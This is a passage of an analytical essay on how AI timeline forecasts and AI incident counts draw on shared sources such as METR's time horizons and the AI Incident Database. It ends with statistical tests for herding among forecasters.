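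In April 2026, the AI Futures Project gave four main reasons for moving its timelines earlier, and three of them came from METR's time horizons. It switched to a new version of METR's measurements, added newly tested AI models, and shortened its estimate of how long the horizon takes to double. That estimate fell from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40 at Kokotajlo's new one, so a change of this size can bring a distant milestone more than a year closer.

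Part of this movement came from a change in how METR measured horizons. METR (2026) had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the horizons of many existing models. Most new estimates fell within the old margins of error, but the trend changed slightly, which affected every forecast that extended it.

The fourth reason was closer to opinion. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need to handle tasks that take a person three years, with an 80 percent success rate. He lowered this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6, a new model from Anthropic, had impressed him. The change removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the doubling time stays at four months. The forecasters also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting that AI would soon automate their work. They reasoned that if nobody at those companies expected automated coding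 by 2029, there would be good reason to doubt it.

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* added two methods to the one based on time horizons. One extrapolated the growth in AI companies' revenue. The other, which they preferred, extrapolated the growth in coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at those companies.

The three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters took as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement would be more encouraging if the methods were fully separate, but each one sets the same quantity in the same model, the computing power (adjusted for better algorithms) that an Automated Coder would require. If the rest of the model is wrong, all three dates will be wrong.

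Coding uplift also brought other people's opinions into the forecast, and here it is possible to calculate their influence. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2 and assumed that an Automated Coder would correspond to 20. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so it has to rise from 1 to 19. That takes

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings.

Anthropic's staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, who both sensed that growth was slower. With this simple method, the change moved the milestone from 15 months away to 21 months away, in May 2028.

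The AI Futures forecasters' estimate of present uplift also drew on several sources, including an Anthropic survey in which staff put the speed-up at fourfold on average, a METR experiment that had found a much smaller speed-up, and a private estimate by Greenblatt. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed the same fourfold figure and cited an estimate from Greenblatt. Both Todd and the forecasters were sceptical of the survey, but because both relied partly on Greenblatt to correct it, their doubts are not fully independent.

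The main source for the November 2026 revision was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

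The AI Futures forecasters took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which is roughly 2 raised to the power of 0.8. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of a multiplier that high by November had been less than 4 percent. When they kept only the simulations that matched it, the median arrival date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027.

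That result depends on the estimated acceleration, which varies widely. Lorica notes that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. Starting from 1.4, the same arithmetic gives an AI contribution of only about 1.3.

The forecasters also tried several simpler methods, most of which pointed to 2027. One extended Anthropic's graph of how much of its research AI had automated, and gave late 2027. This analysis and METR's report were done by different people, but both start from data inside Anthropic, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether other companies are speeding up too.

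Readers outside Anthropic and METR can check only part of this root, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The map should list the published measurements as evidence and the 80 percent figure as METR's opinion, even though METR had evidence for it.

### Who cited whom in November

Many other people published shorter timelines, or arguments for them, within two weeks of METR's report. Those who gave reasons mostly cited METR rather than the AI Futures Project.

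In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. He cited METR, but wrote that his views had been changing for three months, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics and other fields with checkable answers. He also thanked Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on much of the essay.

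*Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) cites METR and quotes Cotra's reading of its report. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) also uses both, reporting METR's doubling and an estimate by Cotra. Cotra's post was a commentary on METR's report, and she had not seen the redacted parts. Counting METR and Cotra as two separate sources therefore counts METR twice, though Cotra added some reasoning of her own, including an estimate that AI would have to multiply researchers' labour by about ten to double overall progress.

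| Published | Forecaster or commentator | Cites METR's report | Other visible links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 November | Cotra | Yes | Works at METR; comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland; modelling help from Greenblatt |
| 10 November | Lifland and colleagues | Yes | Anthropic's automation graph |
| 11 November | Häggström | Yes | Cotra; Anthropic's automation graph |
| 13 November | Patel | Yes | Help from Larsen |
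| 19 November | Linch | Yes | Cotra |

A forecaster who changed their timeline in the same weeks without giving reasons would appear on the map with no arrow, because the timing alone wouldn't show whether they were responding to METR, the AI Futures Project, or neither.

Retelling can also change a number. Cotra wrote that Anthropic's progress had doubled compared with the previous twelve months, while Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Linch changed METR's "about 80 percent" to "almost all". Such differences can help with tracing, because a later forecaster who repeats an unusual version of a fact probably got it from the person who introduced that version, even if she cites another source.

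Sometimes shared vocabulary is the only visible sign of influence. Mowshowitz rejected the AI Futures Project's claim that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, but he used the project's definition of the term, so the earlier forecast shaped the question he answered.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) was partly a response to the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters to the new model's 8. Its author, a METR researcher, objected that changing one assumption about time horizons could move the older model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project also uses METR's data, so the influence runs in both directions.

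### Moving together without copying

In April 2026, a forecaster charted how individuals' predicted dates for general AI had changed since 2023. The chart covers only people who had made at least two forecasts with specific dates, some statement of uncertainty and roughly similar definitions. Most of them moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. In 2025 most moved them later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the Metaculus community and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their date moved it earlier.

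The chart's maker took these movements as a reason to change their own forecast. That can be sensible for someone who has not seen the evidence behind the movements, but someone who has already accounted for the same new AI models and time horizons would be counting that evidence twice. Suppose a METR result moves Asha's date from 2032 to 2030. She then sees that Ben and Carla have also moved their dates two years earlier because of the same result, and she moves hers another year earlier to reflect their agreement, even though it adds no new evidence.

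The chart's maker grouped the forecasts into four periods, so a forecast from August 2025 could appear as "late 2025" next to one from December. This makes the chart easier to read but removes the order of forecasts within each period, which is needed to trace which ones drew on earlier ones.

METR's measurement of Claude Opus 4.6 is an example of shared news from early 2026. In January, Cotra had forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that by March, METR's estimate was already about 12 hours and her forecast seemed much too conservative. The AI Futures Project used the same measurement in its April revision, so both could have moved in the same direction without either copying the other.

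This shared source had a large margin of error, with a 95 percent range for the new model of 5.3 to 66 hours. If the estimate was too high, it misled everyone who relied on it in the same direction. METR's time horizons had already influenced forecasts in several ways. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) used their doubling time of about 135 days, compared with about 185 days in 2024. Epoch AI found strong evidence that AI progress had sped up in three of the four measures it tested, including METR's time horizon.

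Forecasters who make the same mistake will correct it in the same direction. Most groups had expected AI to progress too slowly, as Todd found in October 2026, so a report of faster progress was likely to lead them all to forecast earlier dates. Those who already expected fast progress had less to correct. Mowshowitz read the same METR report and made only a minor change, because he had made his major ones earlier.

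Copying is easier to detect when a forecast changes without any public news. The AI Futures Project's move to later dates in December 2025 came mostly from its own modelling. If other forecasters had also moved their dates later in the following weeks, without new data or comments on the model, copying would have been a good explanation. The November 2026 revision is a poor test because METR's report had come out five days earlier and would have changed many people's forecasts anyway. An experiment might separate copying from shared news where a map cannot, perhaps by withholding earlier forecasts from some members of an expert panel such as LEAP.

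### Five forecasts with two roots

Suppose five forecasters publish median dates for the same milestone, an Automated Coder, in the same month. Asha reads an evaluator's report on how fast AI is improving and publishes 2028. Ben reads the same report and also publishes 2028, citing Asha only for her definition of the milestone. Carla has no data and averages Asha's and Ben's dates. Dev has not read the report or the other forecasts, and estimates 2032 from orders for computer chips. Ella averages Carla's and Dev's dates.

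```
Report      -> Asha -> Carla -> Ella
Report      -> Ben  -> Carla
Chip orders -> Dev  -> Ella
```

There is no arrow from Asha to Ben, because his date did not depend on hers. Following the other arrows back gives the share of each forecast that comes from each root.

| Forecaster | Median | Share from the report | Share from chip orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 2028 | 100% | 0% |
| Ben | 2028 | 100% | 0% |
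| Carla | 2028 | 100% | 0% |
| Dev | 2032 | 0% | 100% |
| Ella | 2030 | 50% | 50% |
| Average of all five | 2029.2 | 70% | 30% |

The average gives the report 70 percent of the weight because more people used it. A reader who thinks the report and the chip data are independent and equally reliable should weight them equally, which gives 2030. If she thinks the report's typical error is half that of the chip data, she should give the report four times the weight, which gives 2028.8. The right weight doesn't depend on how many people repeated the report's date in either case.

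## Tracing how AI incident estimates reuse earlier counts

Estimates of AI incidents draw on fewer original sources than AI timelines do. Most start from one of two databases, the AI Incident Database or the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Both rely mainly on news reports, so an increase in news coverage can raise many published estimates at once, even if AI is causing no more harm than before.

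### How an event becomes part of a count

Contributors send the AI Incident Database news articles and occasionally legal filings, academic papers or social media posts. Editors decide whether each submission describes "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving AI, and group all the articles about one event into a single incident.

A small number of people submit many of the reports in the database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, found that most contributors had submitted one report while a handful had submitted hundreds, and that the most prolific were current or former editors. Their interests can affect the count. For example, seven incidents involve police use of ShotSpotter,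 a product that locates gunfire from sound recordings, and Richards and colleagues suspect that this number partly reflects what a small team of editors chose to submit.

The OECD identifies AI incidents mostly with software. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same happening into "events", and language models then examine about 1,000 AI-related events a day. The models label an event an incident if AI led to harm, a hazard if it plausibly could have, and unrelated otherwise. They then check the individual articles and can change an event's label if most of its articles don't support it. A last step merges events that seem to be the same.

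The OECD says in one place that its monitor records about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it records about 30. By either figure, the software rejects nearly every event, so small changes in its models can greatly change the count. If the models accepted 1 percent of the events they now reject, they would add about 10 records a day, which would double the lower figure or raise the higher one by a third. The OECD changed its models in November 2024 and has been reclassifying older entries, so a total copied earlier may no longer match the monitor's current total.

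The OECD's monitor can also count an event more than once, because its software collects articles for four days after the event and later articles are likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

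Many harms never get as far as either database. Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass:

1. Someone can detect the harm.
2. Someone recognises that AI was involved.
3. Someone makes a record, and the record survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
6. The event fits the database's definition.

Incident counts easily include a shocking chatbot reply that spreads widely in English, but they may miss a credit-scoring model that penalizes people in certain postcodes, especially in a country with little English-language media.

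The pass rates of the six filters multiply, so a small increase in each can raise the final count a lot. If 73 percent of harms pass each filter, about 15 percent pass all six (0.73⁶ ≈ 0.15). If 78 percent pass each one, about 23 percent pass all six, which raises the count by about half.

### The latest totals

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the AI Incident Database and gives 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55 percent. The yearly total had stayed below 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which collects incidents much more broadly, recorded 435 in January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months.

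Stanford HAI points out that both databases show a sharp increase. Their agreement is good evidence against an error in only one of them, such as a change in one editor's habits. But Mengesha and colleagues think the two databases draw on largely overlapping news sources, so both counts would rise if journalists wrote more about AI failures. The agreement is therefore weak evidence that AI is doing more harm.

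Repetition can make the evidence look even stronger. Our World in Data republishes the AI Index series, and a United Nations University page repeats the figures of 233 and 362, but the 362 in all three places is the same count from one database.

An earlier count can influence a later estimate in three ways. A forecaster can use it as a baseline, the attention it draws can lead people to report more incidents, and its definition of an incident can determine what later counts include.

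### Earlier totals as a baseline

Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website, asked how many AI incidents and hazards the OECD would record in healthcare, drugs and biotechnology from February to May 2026 (*How many total AI incidents and hazards*, 2026). The question text listed the totals for the same months in 2024 (59) and 2025 (103). Forecasters could also see the crowd's current forecast beside the answer options.

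The table shows the crowd forecast on the opening day, with some simple calculations that a forecaster could have made from the printed figures.

| Total for February to May 2026 | Crowd forecast | Simple calculation that gives this answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 75 | 0% | None |
| 75 to 104 | 7% | Same total as in 2025: 103 |
| 105 to 134 | 72.5% | Four months like May 2025, which had 32: 128 |
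| 135 to 164 | 18.5% | Same increase as the year before: 147 |
| 165 or more | 2% | Same percentage growth as the year before: 180 |

Each option started at 20 percent, and within a day the crowd had moved most of its probability to one answer. The printed totals probably helped, but they don't fully explain the choice, since different calculations from them lead to four different answers. Forecasters could also check more recent months in the OECD's chart. The forecast would look the same whether they had used 103 sensibly as evidence or anchored on it.

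The earlier total may have influenced the answer options too. One boundary falls just above last year's total of 103, so choosing between the second and third options mostly means deciding whether the new total will be higher. The crowd put 93 percent on the three options above that boundary. With wider or narrower ranges, the same beliefs would have produced different percentages.

### A forecast of 1,900 incidents in 2030

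Statistical models depend on earlier counts even more directly. A team that began its work at a forecasting hackathon trained a model on the AI Incident Database and forecast that recorded incidents would rise 6- to 11-fold by 2030. Its median forecasts were 302 incidents in 2025 and 1,902 in 2030, with a 90 percent interval of roughly 1,250 to 2,500 for 2030.

The team used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

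log(expected incidents) = *a* + *b* × year,

so the expected number grows by the same percentage every year. The team let the growth rate change in 2021, when recorded incidents had begun to climb, and gave recent years more weight. From 2025 onwards, the median forecast grows by about 45 percent a year.

The team also required that the forecast never fall. The predicted increase is therefore partly an assumption, and only the size of the increase comes from the data.

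A second model divided the total among types of incident and gave extra weight to types whose share had recently surged. It forecast that deliberate misuse of AI would rise from 83 incidents in 2024 to 691 in 2030. If a burst of news coverage caused part of the recent surge, the model projected the effect of that coverage years ahead. The team recommended that policymakers concentrate on the fastest-growing types.

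The headline figure of 6- to 11-fold depends heavily on the baseline. The team compared its 2030 interval with 215 incidents, which it described as an adjusted figure for 2025. But its table gives 215 as the 2024 total and 302 as the forecast for 2025.

| Baseline | Incidents | Rise to 1,250 | Rise to 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team's total for 2024 | 215 | 5.8-fold | 11.6-fold |
| The team's median forecast for 2025 | 302 | 4.1-fold | 8.3-fold |
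| AI Index total for 2025 | 362 | 3.5-fold | 6.9-fold |

Multiplying the latest AI Index total by 6 and 11 would give 2,172 to 3,982 incidents, far above the model's forecast. This mistake would be easy to make because people often remember a multiple without its baseline. The sources also differ on the count for the starting year, 2024. The AI Index gives 233 incidents and the team had 215, possibly because the team left out incidents that nobody had yet labelled by type.

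To test the model, the team used only the data from before each year to forecast that year's total.

| Year | Model's forecast | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 |

The model's average error was about 16 incidents, compared with 26 for a simple rule that extended the recent average. Most of the model's advantage came from 2024, and the simple rule did better in 2023. The model's forecasts were too low every time, and its median of 302 for 2025 was also below the AI Index's later figure of 362. These underestimates so far are a reason not to dismiss its forecast of 1,902 as absurdly high.

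I would trust the interval much less. A pure Poisson model with an average of 1,902 would give a 90 percent interval of only about 1,830 to 1,970, because it accounts for chance but not for error in the growth rate. The team widened the range by simulating uncertain growth, and tuned the amount of uncertainty until all three test years fell inside their intervals. Three years is very little data for tuning, since even intervals that are right only half the time would include all three outcomes one time in eight. The team also tested the model one year ahead, while the main forecast is for five years ahead.

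The team stated that it was forecasting recorded incidents rather than all harm. It also noted that one person had compiled half of the database's reports and that growth would probably level off once people had fully adopted AI.

### When only reporting grows

Suppose AI causes 1,000 harms every year. A database records 15 percent of them in the first year and 23 percent in the second, so its count rises from 150 to 230. A forecaster who sees only the counts calculates a growth rate of 53 percent and extends it for five more years.

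| Year | Actual harms | Reported incidents | Share reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 230 | 23% |
| 3 (forecast) | 1,000 | 353 | 35% |
| 4 (forecast) | 1,000 | 541 | 54% |
| 5 (forecast) | 1,000 | 829 | 83% |
| 6 (forecast) | 1,000 | 1,271 | 127% |
| 7 (forecast) | 1,000 | 1,949 | 195% |

By the seventh year, the forecaster predicts about 1,950 reported incidents, nearly twice as many as occur. The error comes from treating growth in reporting as growth in harm, not from her arithmetic. The share of incidents reported cannot exceed 100 percent.

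These figures are close to those of the hackathon team, whose recorded total rose from 149 in 2023 to 215 in 2024 and whose median forecast for 2030 was 1,902. But nobody knows how many harms AI causes, so the example doesn't show that the team's forecast is impossible. If the database captures only 1 percent of harms, better reporting alone could raise the count tenfold, and it would still cover only 10 percent of them. The forecast could then be right about the count even if harm stayed the same.

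Reporting can also fall as harm rises. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI systems, suggests that journalists may cover AI failures less as those failures become routine. If harms tripled from 1,000 to 3,000 while the share reported halved from 15 to 7.5 percent, the count would rise from 150 to 225, almost exactly as it did when harm stayed flat and reporting improved. A reader can't tell from the counts alone which of the two happened.

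### Attention that raises the next count

Both databases collect news reports, and a published estimate can itself become news. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that four days later the *Guardian* called the post a study in its headline, "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

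Such a headline could lead readers to look for deepfake scams and submit them, which would raise the next count. The OECD's software might also collect the article itself, since Mengesha and colleagues found that the software sometimes records articles about general patterns as separate events. Nobody has shown that this post raised either count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the database also encourages submissions with a public leaderboard of contributors.

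Self-driving cars provide better evidence that attention affects the count. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, so Abraham and colleagues could compare officially reported collisions with incidents in the AI Incident Database. From 2019 to early 2025, the correlation between the two monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for a two-month delay in reporting raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

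The two sources moved in opposite directions after Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023. Cruise's collisions fell to almost zero, while incidents recorded in the database rose somewhat because the suspension attracted so much coverage. A forecaster who relied on the database might have concluded that the roads had become more dangerous.

An estimate entered in a database can also later be treated as a count of harms. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to estimate how many self-harm cases involving chatbots the AI Incident Database contained, and got 2 for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries accounted for nearly all of the increase. One concerned OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other was an assessment of harmful chatbot characters. Anyone who added up the harms would have counted these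 entries as thousands, although neither described a single event.

### Definitions that later counts inherit

Sidhu and colleagues found that databases often use definitions from earlier work, and forecasters then use the databases' definitions. The AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the OECD classes events that could plausibly have caused harm separately, as hazards. The definition of a serious incident in the European Union's AI Act covers only harm that has happened. California's law for developers of the most advanced AI models also covers some deceptive behaviour by a model before any harm occurs.

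Including hazards can affect a count more than any real change in harm. By mid-2026 the OECD had recorded 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, so including hazards raises its total by 58 percent. The Good Judgment Open question included both, so comparing its answer with a count of incidents alone would show a large difference unrelated to healthcare.

Sidhu and colleagues also list what counts as one incident as an unsolved problem. Suppose a chatbot gives the same dangerous medical advice to 500 people. A database might record one faulty chatbot, 500 injured people, or several dozen incidents because newspapers reported that many of the cases. Each choice is defensible, but a forecast based on one way of counting cannot be compared with an outcome based on another.

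People have a good reason to keep the definition used in an existing series, because changing it would make past and future years hard to compare. Stanford HAI continues to use the AI Incident Database as its main source partly because the database's records are stable. This makes the trend easier to read, but any harm the database tends to miss will also be missing from the AI Index every year.

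### Correcting for exposure

Three 2026 papers try to separate changes in harm from changes in AI use by comparing harm with exposure.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated that American users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. They estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of conversations with bad responses rose about 1.7-fold while the total number tripled, so the share with bad responses fell from 60 to 33 percent.

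That fall is less well supported than it looks. The conclusion that chatbots became safer rests on OpenAI's tests of its own models and on the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved as much. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's tests. Dividing that estimate by the number of conversations gives back OpenAI's share, averaged over the year. They put the share of bad responses at about 60 percent until July 2025 and 8 percent by the end of the year. They rated their confidence as medium and gave a 59 percent probability that exposure had risen while the rate fell.

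Trout and colleagues measured AI more broadly, combining incidents from the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and company disclosures and comparing the result with an index of AI use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 350 percent a year, so the ratio of incidents to use fell by about 80 percent over the period.

The size of the fall depends on the denominator. The ratio of public incidents to business spending on AI models, which had grown 25-fold, fell by 91 percent in two years. The ratio of OpenAI's content-moderation actions to daily ChatGPT messages fell by only 12.5 percent in one year. Spending is a poor measure of exposure if most recorded incidents involve ordinary consumers, and moderation actions can rise because a company is getting better at finding violations. A falling ratio could also mean that people now report a smaller share of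 incidents, which Trout and colleagues suspect is happening in the AI Incident Database.

Self-driving cars have the most natural measure of exposure, which is distance. Abraham and colleagues counted 39 incidents against 23.4 million miles of autonomous driving in California from December 2020 to November 2024, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate declined, though the decline was not statistically significant. The count also included some incidents outside California, while the mileage figures cover only California.

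### Correcting for delay and attention

The newest months in a database always look too quiet, because some reports have not arrived yet. Abraham and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how long past reports took. For self-driving cars, the curve they fitted implies that about 59 percent of reports arrive within 30 days of an incident and 82 percent within 180 days. If a database holds 6 incidents from 30 days ago, the corrected estimate is

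6 / 0.59 ≈ 10.

This correction works only if reporting delays stay the same. Suppose public interest has grown and 80 percent of reports now arrive within 30 days. The right estimate is then 6 / 0.8 = 7.5, and the correction gives a number a third too high. The correction matters much less for deepfakes, because their median delay since 2021 has been one day.

The hackathon team had a similar problem with 2025 because the year was not yet over. It estimated the full-year total by scaling up the incidents recorded so far, based on the share of a year's incidents that had usually been recorded by that month in earlier years. If reporting had become faster, this estimate would also have been too high.

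Abraham and colleagues added Google searches for "deepfake" to a statistical model of deepfake incidents to correct for public attention. Greater search interest was associated with 1.88 times as many incidents, but the result was not statistically significant. They measured exposure by the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight deepfake tools. With both adjustments, the lasting rise in incidents began in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged.

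People also search for deepfakes because deepfakes have harmed someone. If a wave of scams increases both searches and incident reports, removing the effect of searches removes some of the real increase. GitHub bookmarks may reflect attention as well as use. I would treat the earlier starting date as a reason to distrust the raw count, not as a reliable date for when the harm began.

An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, avoids part of the problem by looking at each topic's share of media coverage, which doesn't change if coverage of every topic doubles. But shares can mislead in another way. If privacy harms stay constant while child-safety harms double, privacy's share still falls.

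Abraham and colleagues concluded that statistical corrections were not enough, and that experts who know how people use a given AI system should interpret the results. This is sensible, but two corrected estimates may then share an expert's opinion as well as a database. Anyone tracing such an estimate should therefore record who interpreted it.

### Whether incident estimates move forecasters

There is little direct evidence that a published incident estimate has changed a later forecaster's number. Timeline forecasters often name the people who influenced them, but the hackathon team had hardly any forecasts to copy. It took its data from the AI Incident Database and said it had found only descriptions of past incidents, and no earlier work that built and tested a forecast. Good Judgment Open showed forecasters both earlier totals and the crowd's forecast, but its figures are not enough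 to separate the effects of these from that of other research. The *Guardian* headline is evidence that an incident database can influence a journalist, but not that a published estimate has influenced a forecaster.

For now, shared data explains the similarity between incident estimates much better than copied opinions do. The table shows where each estimate's information about harm came from.

| Estimate | Source of the information about harm |
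|---|---|
| Stanford HAI's yearly totals | AI Incident Database |
| Our World in Data's yearly totals | AI Incident Database, through the AI Index |
| Hackathon team's forecast for 2030 | AI Incident Database |
| Trout and colleagues' incident index | AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Abraham and colleagues' rate for self-driving cars | AI Incident Database |
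| Good Judgment Open's healthcare forecast | OECD monitor and forecasters' own research |
| Mengesha and colleagues' chatbot estimate | OpenAI's figures |

Five of the seven estimates use the AI Incident Database, and the OECD's monitor draws on much of the same news coverage. Another forecast based on either database would add little new evidence about how much harm AI causes. Records that don't depend on journalists, such as California's mandatory collision reports, would add more.

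## Testing a set of forecasts for herding

Tracing sources works only if forecasters disclose them. Statistical tests instead check the published numbers for signs of herding, sometimes using the outcomes as well. Economists designed most of these tests for company earnings, inflation and exchange rates, where new outcomes arrive every month or quarter. The simplest test needs little data but can't distinguish herding from forecasters relying on the same evidence. A better test can, but it needs many resolved forecasts, which AI forecasters have only begun to accumulate.

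### Comparing the spread with the error

When forecasts are close together but all far from the outcome, copying is an obvious possible explanation. Guedj and Bouchaud (2018), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, looked for this pattern in forecasts of company earnings in the United States, Europe and Japan between 1987 and 2004. About 11 analysts followed the average American company. The typical forecast error was three to ten times the spread between analysts' forecasts.

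Guedj and Bouchaud considered whether analysts might agree because they all used the same information. They argued that the spread of the forecasts should then have been about as large as their error, and that only copying could explain why it was smaller.

That argument overlooks errors that forecasters share. Suppose each forecast's error has two parts. One is common to everybody, because they all relied on the same misleading evidence or because something happened that nobody foresaw. The other is the forecaster's own. The spread reflects only the second part, so

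typical error / spread = √(1 + shared variance / own variance).

With a shared error of five years and an individual error of one year, the ratio is √26, or about 5.1. That is well within the range for the earnings forecasts, even though none of these imaginary forecasters has seen another's work. If they had no private information and drew the same correct conclusion from one public report, the spread would be zero and the ratio infinite.

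The earnings data contain slight evidence that shared surprises caused some of the errors. Errors for companies in the same industry tended to be correlated, as they would be if a jump in fuel prices surprised everyone who followed airlines. Copying among the analysts of one airline would not by itself link their errors to errors about another airline.

Forecasts also move closer together when forecasters justifiably learn from the consensus. When the consensus was twice as accurate as Carla's own model, her best choice was to give her model a weight of 20 percent. If everyone did the same, their published dates would be only a fifth as far apart as their private estimates, even though nobody would be herding.

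A small spread is still mildly reassuring. Guedj and Bouchaud found a correlation of 0.46 between how much analysts disagreed and how wrong they were, so closer agreement tended to go with smaller errors. But their fitted line predicted an error even where analysts agreed perfectly.

Researchers can measure the spread of long AI timelines but not yet their error. Even when a milestone arrives, it will provide only one outcome to compare the forecasts with, however many people made them.

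### Watching whether the spread narrows

If later forecasters copy the current median, forecasts should cluster around it and the spread should shrink as more people join. Critics of Metaculus had suggested that its users were doing this, because its points system seemed to reward lazy users who repeated the median. One researcher checked 626 resolved yes-or-no questions that ran for less than a year, concentrating on the first quarter of the time each question was open to limit the effect of news.

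He measured the spread by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the forecasts. He also measured how far the median moved each time the number of forecasters doubled.

| Forecasters so far | Interquartile range | Average move in the median since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6 points | – |
| 4 | 22.2 points | 11.6 points |
| 8 | 21.1 points | 9.4 points |
| 16 | 20.5 points | 7.2 points |
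| 32 | 20.9 points | 7.4 points |

The range did not shrink. The first two rows are the least reliable, because the quartiles of two or four numbers depend heavily on the formula used, but the range was also flat from 8 forecasters to 32. With a bell-shaped spread, the range would have fallen from about 21 points to about 13 if the first eight forecasters had all worked alone and a quarter of the final 32 had repeated the median.

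The median also kept moving. If independent forecasters answer from the same evidence, each doubling should cut the average move by about 30 percent, so a first move of 11.6 points should have shrunk to about 4 by the last row. It shrank only to 7.4. If forecasters had copied one another, the median would have settled even sooner. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which helps to keep the median moving, and some news will have arrived despite the precautions. The direction of one move did not predict the direction of the next, as one would expect from people who learn correctly.

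The study can't rule out a steady amount of copying. If one forecaster in ten had repeated the median from the start, the range would have been too narrow in every row but would not have shrunk from one row to the next. A commenter on the study found a sign of such copying. Metaculus users favor multiples of five, but suspiciously many forecasts exactly equalled the median even when it was not one.

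Forecasts can pile up at the displayed median without herding, because honest forecasts also cluster near it. A tester should therefore compare the number of forecasts at the median with the numbers one point higher and one point lower. The median of an odd number of forecasts is always one of those forecasts, so each forecast should be compared with the median displayed just before it was made, not with one that includes it.

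Copying should also stop the crowd from becoming more accurate as it grows. In the Metaculus study, each doubling of the crowd lowered the average squared error by 0.012, from a starting point of around 0.2, but the 95 percent range ran from a decrease of 0.026 to an increase of 0.002. Slow improvement wouldn't prove copying, because adding forecasters who share evidence also does little to improve the crowd's accuracy.

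*Do financial analysts herd* applies similar logic to earnings analysts and reaches a different result. In its model, the spread of forecasts falls as more forecasters join if each gains by being near the others, and rises if each gains by standing apart. Using a natural experiment, it finds strong evidence that analysts have an incentive to herd. Both results could be right, because analysts have careers at stake while Metaculus users mostly have points.

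Forecasters who each report their own honest view can still converge as new information arrives. Guedj and Bouchaud found that analysts' forecasts drew together as the earnings announcement approached, and took this as a further sign of herding, but companies also reveal more about their results as the date nears. Forecasts of an AI model's year-end benchmark score should likewise be closer together in December than in January, even without herding.

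### Following each forecaster's revisions

Another test follows individual forecasters. Suppose Carla forecasts 2034 when the consensus is 2030, then revises her forecast to 2032. If people above the consensus usually revise downwards and people below it usually revise upwards, they appear to be herding. An economist fits a line that predicts each revision from how far the earlier forecast was above or below the consensus, and a negative slope counts as herding. The test requires two forecasts from each person and a record of the consensus, but not outcomes, so it could already be used on AI timelines.

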